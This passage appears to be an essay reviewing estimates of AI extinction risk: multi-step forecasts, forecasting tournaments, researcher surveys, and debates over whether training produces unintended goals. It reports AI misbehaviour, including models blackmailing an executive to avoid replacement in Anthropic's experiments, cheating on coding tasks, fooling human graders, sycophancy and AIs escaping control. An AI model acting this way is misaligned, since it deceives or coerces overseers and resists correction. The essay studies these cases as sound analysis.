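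That calculation could be abused in the same way. The blogger TFD argues in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that people can exaggerate a risk by listing many separate routes to disaster and slightly overestimating each. Ten routes at 4 per cent each add up to 40 per cent, but if someone guesses 8 per cent for each, the total is 80 per cent. TFD adds that people rarely do this sum openly and are more likely to say that there are many routes to disaster, leaving the reader to imagine a high total.

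### Harms's reply and the answers to it

Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge of fallacy. He replied that his estimate for each step assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful but thinks Bentham's Bulldog makes all three errors Yudkowsky describes.

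Harms's most convincing example concerns the two alignment steps. One reason Bentham's Bulldog gives for thinking better methods would probably work is that developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behaviour they want. But by that step he is supposed to be assuming that this kind of training has failed. Harms suggests merging the two steps into one with a 91 per cent chance of success. The total would stay the same, but readers would see that it depends on being 91 per cent sure that developers will align superintelligence, which sounds much bolder than 70 per cent at each of two steps.

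Harms also shows that dividing a forecast into steps can make disaster look likely. To survive the next hundred years with superintelligence, humanity must survive every one of those years. If a forecaster who knows nothing about any particular year modestly gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving each one, the chance of disaster over the century comes to 63 per cent.

He is less convincing about near misses. He argues that a shutdown would save humanity only if an AI was frightening and people noticed, banded together, won, and banned the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five is only about one in three, so he considers 60 per cent far too high. But he is using the method he criticises, and it has the same weakness here. People frightened enough to band together against an AI would also be more likely to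 keep it banned, so the combined chance could be well above one in three.

Harms also objects that the five steps leave out some routes to disaster. One hostile superintelligence might threaten everyone even if most others were aligned, or people might gradually lose power through economic competition. He mentions misuse too, though Bentham's Bulldog estimates that separately.

Harms had attacked the idea that one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, would be enough to align a superintelligence. In the main correction to Harms, a commenter, 1a3orn, pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog was probably using the technique's name as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods in general. Bentham's Bulldog confirmed this, and Harms conceded that his criticism had been too narrow. However, the correction makes the double counting worse, because if the first alignment step covers all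 the ordinary methods, fewer are left to justify optimism at the second.

Harms would replace the five steps with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. He would count a ban after a warning shot under the first, because someone who expects a ban to save us agrees with MIRI that the technology is too dangerous to build. Under this grouping, if people built superintelligence and nothing made them shut it down, Bentham's Bulldog's own figures would imply a 7.2 per cent chance of disaster (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8), nearly three times his headline number.

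### Where the estimates differ

Multiplying the steps is more useful for comparing forecasters than for producing a total. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk by 2070 is at least 5 per cent but thinks that number is much too low. He assigns 85, 95 and 95 per cent to premises like those in Carlsmith's three-premise version, which multiply to about 77 per cent. So the method doesn't always produce a small total if the forecaster gives each step a high probability.

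Soares and Carlsmith give fairly close estimates that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, at 85 and 65 per cent respectively. They disagree more about whether such systems will be much harder to build safely, which Soares puts at 95 per cent and Carlsmith at 35, and whether misaligned systems will cause an existential catastrophe if deployed, which Soares puts at 95 per cent and Carlsmith at 20.

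Evidence of rapid AI progress would most directly raise the probabilities for Timelines and Incentives. If both were certain, Carlsmith's original product would double to about 10 per cent, but the superforecasters' would still be only 0.3 per cent. Faster progress alone would therefore do little to bring the two estimates closer. Evidence about whether people can contain misaligned AI after a serious failure would matter far more.

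The totals are much less reliable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Given that uncertainty, the difference between his original 5 per cent and Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 per cent means very little, especially as Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and Bentham's Bulldog's has no end date.

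## Forecasting tournaments and surveys of AI researchers

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog each estimated the risk by their own reasoning. Another method is to ask many people, preferably ones with a record of being right, and reward them for careful answers. In the best-known exercise of this kind, superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 3 per cent.

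### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and climate.

A tournament normally rewards people when their forecasts come true, which can't work for extinction. Before this tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom helped organise it, wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for distant ones.

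According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers therefore offered money instead for arguments that persuaded other participants, for correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and for correct guesses about what other participants would say. The last method, known as reciprocal scoring, assumes that careful forecasters will arrive at similar answers, so the best way to predict them is to think carefully oneself.

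The median superforecaster's final forecast put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, so the chance that no one survives should be slightly lower. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 1 per cent for superforecasters and 6 per cent for specialists. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger.

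Four months of argument barely changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This counts somewhat against their judgement, although the sceptics were just as hard to persuade.

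Neither group was a neutral sample of informed opinion. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42 per cent of the specialists, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meet-up of effective altruists, whose movement takes AI risk very seriously. About half of the specialists also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, recalled that many of his fellow superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype. One of them found it very mysterious how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, even among the specialists. There is therefore some reason to think that the specialists' estimate of 3 per cent is too high and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent too low.

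Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction (1 in so many) instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought that people used to working with probabilities would be less affected, but the organisers had not looked into this closely.

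Scott Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent at the time, found it hard to dismiss the result as a product of bad incentives or stupidity, because both groups had given sensible answers wherever there was good past data. He lowered his estimate only to between 20 and 25 per cent, because the arguments McCluskey had heard seemed weak to him. He also noted that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a 30 per cent chance of global catastrophe from all causes that summer, against the superforecasters' 9 per cent on a very similar question. Metaculus is popular with people who worry about such risks, so that comparison is not neutral either, but it does show that experienced forecasters disagree.

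### Concerned and sceptical forecasters in 2023

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports on a smaller follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, this time only about AI. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by effective altruists or by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks the two groups read background material and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

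Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse of civilisation. This definition is narrower than usual because it excludes futures in which people live comfortably but have no power. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent during the project. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to arguments they heard during the project.

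Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement. The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. But they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between their forecasts, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair.

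Answering a single question would narrow the disagreement so little partly because the groups were unsure about different things. News about alignment would change the concerned group's views most. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would change their views in response to lethal new technologies, or to AIs that visibly sought power and did harm. In the 2026 incidents that Robins found reassuring, AIs escaped their developers' control. Those incidents are closer to the evidence the sceptics described than anything available in 2023.

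Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90 per cent and the concerned group at 88 per cent. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

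The institute traces the rest of the gap to three other disagreements between the groups: how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction (steps 3 and 4), how well society would respond to the danger (step 5), and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI (step 6).

The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. The concerned group's summary of its case begins with the point that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Lifland makes the same point in criticising Carlsmith's premises.

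The two groups nearly agreed about the longer term. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly across the millennium. Many sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. Quoting their 0.12 per cent as proof that good forecasters think AI is safe therefore misrepresents them.

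In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found a similar pattern. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed about the future and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who is not worried, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever, agree on the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Neither side could look up the answers to the questions that divided them, which helps to explain why the 2023 participants changed their views so little.

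### The forecasters' record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Those on AI progress included three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, at which AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave in 2022 to the actual outcomes.

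| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The same thing happened with later forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in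 July. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months generally arrived within six to 18.

Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, expected faster AI progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He and most other forecasters did correctly expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

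Superforecasters no longer always expect slower progress than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey on when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. According to Todd, it had already reached three hours in April.

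These errors only partly weaken the low estimates for extinction, because someone can be wrong about how capable AI will become and still be right about whether it will kill everyone. The tournament provides a rough way to separate the two. After it ended, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1 per cent, still only a third of the specialists' figure. Most of their doubt therefore concerned the steps after such AI exists, as it did when superforecasters scored Carlsmith's premises.

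One per cent may still be too low, because people will have less time to learn how to control AI if it arrives much sooner than 2070. The 2023 sceptics also put the risk of severe harm at 30 per cent over a thousand years, and they expected AI to take more than four centuries to displace humans as the main force in the world. If that takes decades instead, a larger share of the 30 per cent should fall within this century. Their answers don't show how much of that share would be extinction and how much would be survivable.

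The superforecasters' assumption that the world changes slowly helped them on other subjects. They predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the specialists predicted 0.60 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better individually than a simple rule that extended the current trend. That suggests a blind spot about AI rather than generally poor judgement.

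The institute found that correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. There is therefore little reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent because of their record, or the specialists' 3 per cent because of their smaller errors on benchmarks.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people than tournaments do, but each person gives the questions much less thought. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, whose full report came out in 2026.

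More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 72 per cent wanted researchers to give AI safety a higher priority.

That wording combines extinction with disempowerment, so Maria, the forecaster in the earlier example, would have to answer 25 per cent even though she thinks extinction is only 4 per cent likely. The survey therefore can't show how many researchers accept step 6.

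The question also has no deadline, so its 10 per cent is not directly comparable with the tournament's 3 per cent, which covered only extinction within this century.

The 2023 round asked 1,321 people a question with the same wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as 5 per cent and their mean as 16.2 per cent, which is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median's rise from 5 to 10 per cent in a year may reflect a fairly small shift in opinion. Already in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

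Critics doubt that these surveys measure considered opinion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 survey's question and linked the interest in such scenarios to effective altruism. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand her methods. Self-selection can have a large effect. The average estimate among people who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard was 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken.

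AI researchers are experts in building AI systems, which is only part of the expertise needed to forecast human extinction, and even their forecasts of AI progress have been far off. In the 2024 survey, their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

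Alexander uses the survey to answer commentators who accuse AI companies of inventing the danger to advertise their products or win favourable regulation. He says that most of the people surveyed were academics with no ties to those companies, and that they were worried too. The survey supports this reply well because it is good evidence of what researchers believe, even if it is a poor guide to how likely the disaster is.

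### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates like these should play no part in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that people may make such forecasts for other purposes. But they argue that a government owes people a reason when it restricts what they can do, and that a forecaster's estimate is not by itself a reason.

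Forecasters usually justify a probability by counting similar past events, which they call a reference class. An insurer, for instance, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. Extinction by AI has no reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these provides much evidence about whether humans could lose control of a superintelligence.

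A good theory can make up for a lack of past examples. No large asteroid has struck the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can calculate how often a very large one should hit. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.

Without data or theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI specialists put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to help computers run faster.

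They argue that we can't use forecasters' track records to decide whom to believe either, because ordinary scoring barely penalises mistakes about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would put a one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred. Yet if the two answered different sets of questions about events of every kind, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

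This example overstates the problem. It needs so many forecasts because few of the questions are about rare events and the two people never answer the same ones. If both instead answered the same thousand questions, each about an event with a true chance between 0 and 1 per cent, about five of the events would happen. The cautious forecaster's answers would imply at least ten, a difference usually large enough to notice. People can therefore measure skill at predicting rare events when there are many such events, but they can't do this for extinction.

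Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters predict AI-caused disasters of many sizes (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). The smallest would cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people, and the largest would kill a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters will provide a test of the forecasts' accuracy. So far the AI forecasters give a chance of less than 0.5 per cent that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2030, and less than 5 per cent by 2050. The reference class problem arises again here, because forecasters who are accurate about accidents that kill a thousand people may not be accurate about extinction.

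Harford, an economist and journalist, thinks people often make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to improve their reputations. Even an accurate forecast may be of little use. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about what form computers would take, such as laptops or games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the exact chance of an AI catastrophe would still not know what to guard against.

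Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring may also inflate the estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, but almost none for exaggerating a tiny risk. They add that even a 1 per cent chance of killing billions of people would seem to justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development, so drastic policies could end up being based on a guess.

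A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. By the same reasoning, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. A government that decides against restrictions is also acting on an estimate, even if it is unstated.

They anticipate part of this reply by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. But a rule about who must provide evidence doesn't reduce the danger. Someone who thinks AI companies are exposing others to a risk without their consent could just as easily put the burden on the companies.

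Policies also differ in how precise an estimate of the risk they need. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 per cent chance to 240 million. Precautions with few drawbacks are worth taking at either figure, and the tournament's participants seem to have agreed. Asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, superforecasters and specialists both gave AI the largest share. A long halt to AI development would delay whatever good the technology can do, so whether it is justified could depend on whether the risk is nearer to 0.4 per cent or 40 per cent. Neither tournaments nor surveys have come close to settling that question.

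## The dispute over what goals training produces

Many critics think the weakest step in the argument is step 3, the claim that a superintelligence would have unintended goals. Some, like Bentham's Bulldog, expect alignment by default. Others think training could easily go wrong, but see no good reason to be almost certain that it will.

### Counting the possible goals

One argument for step 3 is that only a tiny fraction of the goals a mind could have would leave people alive and well if a superintelligence pursued them, so whatever goal training produces is probably a bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this counting argument to chatbots in their online supplement. They argue that many different goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly assistant, and that most of those goals would be deadly if a very capable AI pursued them to the limit.

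Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, argued against this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main target was Carlsmith's version, about AIs that behave well in training only so that they can gain power later. They parodied the argument by applying it to how neural networks handle new data. A network can fit its training data perfectly and still give nonsense answers to anything new, and there are vastly more ways to do that than to give sensible answers. Counting would therefore lead us to expect every trained network to fail on new data, yet most do well. The mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely, when training strongly favours some of them, especially simple ones.

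The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, makes a similar point in his 2025 review of the book on X. A gun fired in most directions would miss the target, but we can infer little from that about a shooter's chance of hitting it when they aim.

A small example shows what the argument needs. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and 10 of them are acceptable. If training picked one at random, the chance of an acceptable goal would be 1 per cent. If it made each acceptable goal 1,000 times as likely as any other, the chance would be 91 per cent:

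10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 990) ≈ 0.91

But training might favour some lookalikes just as strongly, such as the goal of pleasing the people who rate the AI's answers. With ten lookalikes, the chance falls to 48 per cent:

10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 10,000 + 980) ≈ 0.48

The total number of bad goals therefore matters much less than how well training separates the right goal from its closest imitations.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *IABIED book review core arguments and counterarguments* defends step 3 without counting possible goals. The commenter thinks that several goals seldom tie for the best score on the training data. But the data contain many small regularities that engineers don't know about, so the goal that scores best may not be the one they expect. For example, an AI with human-like empathy might spend 0.03 per cent of its effort on a mathematics problem wondering whether its overseers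 think well of it. A stranger goal that kept the AI fully focused through ten million problems would score slightly better, so training would favour it. Something like this has already happened with flattery. Human raters rewarded agreeableness more than sincerity, which produced sycophantic models that few engineers had anticipated.

The post's author replied that more varied training helps. In a 2018 study of a simple video game, OpenAI found that AI players coped badly with new levels if they had practised on fewer than 4,000, still had noticeable trouble after 16,000, and did best when every practice level was new. But variety only helps with goals if it separates the intended goal from others that would produce the same behaviour in training. In a later experiment with the same game, the coin that players had to reach was always at the far right during training, and the AI learned to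 run right instead of to find the coin. More levels with the coin in that place would not have corrected this. Engineers must suspect a particular confusion before they can design training to remove it.

### Evolution, breeding and upbringing

The book's main precedent for step 3 is natural selection, which produced people who use contraception. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals for anyone to depart from. It adds that the comparison is outdated because researchers can now observe how AIs behave outside their training conditions, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than an analogy.

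MacAskill thinks the comparison with evolution is fine for introducing the subject but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. AI developers try to make systems that behave well in new situations, whereas evolution did not select for creatures that would go on maximising their offspring in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can observe an AI in a very wide range of settings, including ones designed to provoke it, and can shape it in much finer detail than evolution shaped animals. They can also examine some of its internal workings and train it away from a general desire for power, which evolution strongly favoured.

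Christiano suggested in 2022 that animal breeding would be a better comparison. A breeder chooses which traits to encourage and inspects each generation before producing the next. He thought humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans ran the programme carefully, it might break down only once the humans it produced were far more capable than people today.

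Another group of critics, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), compares training to upbringing in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which don't record what it learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, much as learning changes a brain. Children raised in a society where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will almost certainly come to think so too.

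These three critics founded Mechanize, a startup that develops virtual work environments, according to its launch announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*. AI companies can use such environments to train systems to do people's jobs, so a halt to AI development would hurt the business. This financial stake is a reason to check the critics' arguments carefully, but it doesn't make those arguments wrong.

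In a point-by-point reply to the Mechanize essay, LessWrong user S.K. argues that upbringing is less reliable than the essay suggests. Many societies have condemned extramarital sex as firmly as usury, yet plenty of people raised in them had affairs. Some no doubt sincerely disapproved of their own affairs. An AI that disapproved of seizing power in the same way would not be safe, because it might still seize it.

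Breeding has limits as well, because selection controls only the traits that the selector can see. Tigers are bright orange because the deer they hunt can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing selected against the colour. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs got pugs that struggle to breathe. An AI differs from its makers far more than a dog differs from a wolf, which leaves more room for side effects that nobody is checking for.

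Unlike dog breeders, developers also have to ask what a superintelligence would do if it ruled the world, and they can't test this. An AI without real power isn't facing the real choice, and a clever one would probably doubt any offer of power that looked like an experiment. In his own version of the breeding argument, Christiano concedes that breeding would eventually stop working. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how far away that point is, and how much help people would have from trustworthy AIs by the time they reached it.

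Rob Bensinger, the first-named author of MIRI's *The Problem*, thinks critics make too much of the evolutionary comparison. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger (2025) restates the argument without it. He argues that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives whose combined effect happens to be success. Current AIs, he says, show signs of this, and when companies correct a fault, they seem to hide it instead of removing its cause. For instance, developers may work hard to restrict a model's behavior, but the restrictions fail as soon as a user switches to Portuguese.

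Bensinger first took MacAskill to be fairly relaxed about AI risk. MacAskill replied that he finds the current situation crazy and considers a risk of AI takeover somewhere between 1 and 40 per cent to be high. He puts existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition. He accepts that present alignment work may be insufficient, but asks how anyone can be so confident that it will stay insufficient once AIs are helping and people have had more time. Bensinger's three points make trouble likely, but they don't justify that confidence.

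### Whether good behaviour carries over

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum post, grants that AI takeover is plausible and disputes only Yudkowsky's near-certainty. It fairly describes the difficulty of training an AI to behave well in new situations. Developers train the AI on tasks they can grade and in situations where it can't do much harm. Later, it may have options that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is, and no reward in training could have taught it to refuse them.

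The author thinks obedience might still carry over. Models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. When the author gave Anthropic's model Claude tricky ethical dilemmas, its answers resembled those of a trustworthy person.

Even contraception may not be as bad a precedent as the book suggests. Most people still want children, and they want their own, even though they could ask a sperm bank for a genetically superior father. The author infers that people do care about something close to passing on their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude the opposite, because few people are eager to donate to sperm banks. Both observations are accurate. People kept a version of what evolution selected for, but one that stops at two or three children. If a superintelligence kept a similarly partial version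 of our values, whether it would be tolerable would depend on which parts were missing.

The evidence about instruction-following is also weaker than it looks. An AI that learned to follow instructions in English and also follows them in Portuguese or Python is still doing what its users want under their supervision. We can infer much less from this about how it would behave when nobody could correct it.

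The post's second argument doesn't need obedience to carry over so far. Its author proposes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would leave democratic institutions in charge even with unlimited power. Most humans would fail this test. But developers could start with AIs that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take a human expert a year, and ask them to build a successor that is trustworthy on two-year tasks. That AI would build the next one, and so on, so no generation would have to align anything much cleverer than itself. Several one-year AIs could work together to grade a two-year AI, or train it on old forecasting questions whose answers only they had looked up. The author calls this a "basin of instruction following", because an AI that started anywhere inside it would move towards better alignment.

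MacAskill takes a similar view, and criticizes the book for skipping the period in which people and roughly human-level AIs could work together to align the next generation. His argument depends on how long that period lasts. He expects that once AI automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will take one year, and he puts the chance of a much larger acceleration at 10 to 20 per cent.

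The book argues that any AI able to solve alignment would already be too clever to trust. The post replies that the first generation of AI researchers needs to be only as good as a competent human researcher. Commenters were not persuaded. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that would take a person an hour. Automatic checks can catch much of this cheating, but there is no automatic check for whether a change to an AI has made it more obedient or better at escaping oversight. Another commenter recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because this was easier than grasping it and fooled the human graders. AI could produce alignment research that fools people in the same way.

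The author concedes that AIs might scheme by the time they can do year-long research, but thinks this could go either way. A commenter objected that being unsure is no reason to assume even odds. For example, the last digit of 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 139 might seem equally likely to be any digit, but it must be 0 because 10 is one of the factors. Yudkowsky's supporters believe they have noticed something similar about training, but they have not stated it in a form that most of their critics, including people who have spent years on the problem, recognise as a proof.

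Carlsmith takes a position between the two camps in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with strange motives might still refuse to seize power, but he shares their alarm at relying on such a refusal. He thinks that if developers have to rely on it with early AIs, they should move to a safer arrangement quickly.

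### Whether present AIs can test the argument

Barnett and colleagues object most strongly to how Yudkowsky and Soares handle evidence. They argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations unlike its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because companies trained it to sound friendly. The critics reply that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody. They add that if the theory predicts nothing about any AI before superintelligence, nobody can test it until it is too late.

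The comparison with the colleague is partly fair, since the mere possibility of hidden malice isn't evidence for it. But we know a great deal about how people behave when they are free to do harm, and almost nothing about how AIs would. S.K. adds that no AI could yet survive without humans, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by killing them. Someone who believes in alignment by default and someone who expects extinction should therefore both predict that today's AIs won't try to kill humans, so the absence of attempts doesn't favor either view.

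Yudkowsky and Soares say that some present behaviour supports their view. Their supplement lists six examples, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery, driving users into delusions, and the chatbot Grok's praise of Hitler. They say this is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that every example is distinctly human and rare. S.K. answers with odder cases, such as an obsession with spirals in GPT-4o and two Claude models. S.K. also notes that Grok's outburst apparently followed an instruction merely not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that such an instruction would not turn an ordinary person into a Nazi.

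Whether training gives an AI humanlike or strange drives matters less than both sides suppose. Human drives have produced many tyrants, so an AI with human faults and unlimited power could be disastrous. An AI might also do no harm if its drives were strange but mild.

Bensinger's restatement gives a better test, because it implies that corrections will hold where developers check and fail elsewhere. If corrections kept holding in very different situations, even as models became more capable, that should count against him. But Yudkowsky, whom S.K. quotes, has said there is a decent chance that companies will eventually get delusions among users under control, with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". He could then explain a fault's disappearance as well as its return. The charge of unfalsifiability is justified here, unless someone can tell a fixed fault from a hidden one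 by examining an AI's internal workings or testing it in conditions its developers did not foresee.

The reasons behind bad behaviour are more informative than how bad it is. Three explanations make different predictions:

- An AI with a stable foreign goal would pursue the same unassigned end across unrelated tasks, even when doing so cost it reward.
- An AI that recklessly pursues an assigned task would break limits to finish the job, and would have no further use for its gains afterwards.
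- A reward-seeking AI would aim at its score or its users' approval, and would neglect the task whenever the two came apart.

### Experiments on unintended goals

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 leading models in charge of e-mail at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials. This looks more like a drive for survival than reward-seeking. Critics can answer that the story practically invited the model to play a villain. But in a variant where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the trials where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded the situation was a test. That counts somewhat against play-acting,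 although the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached.

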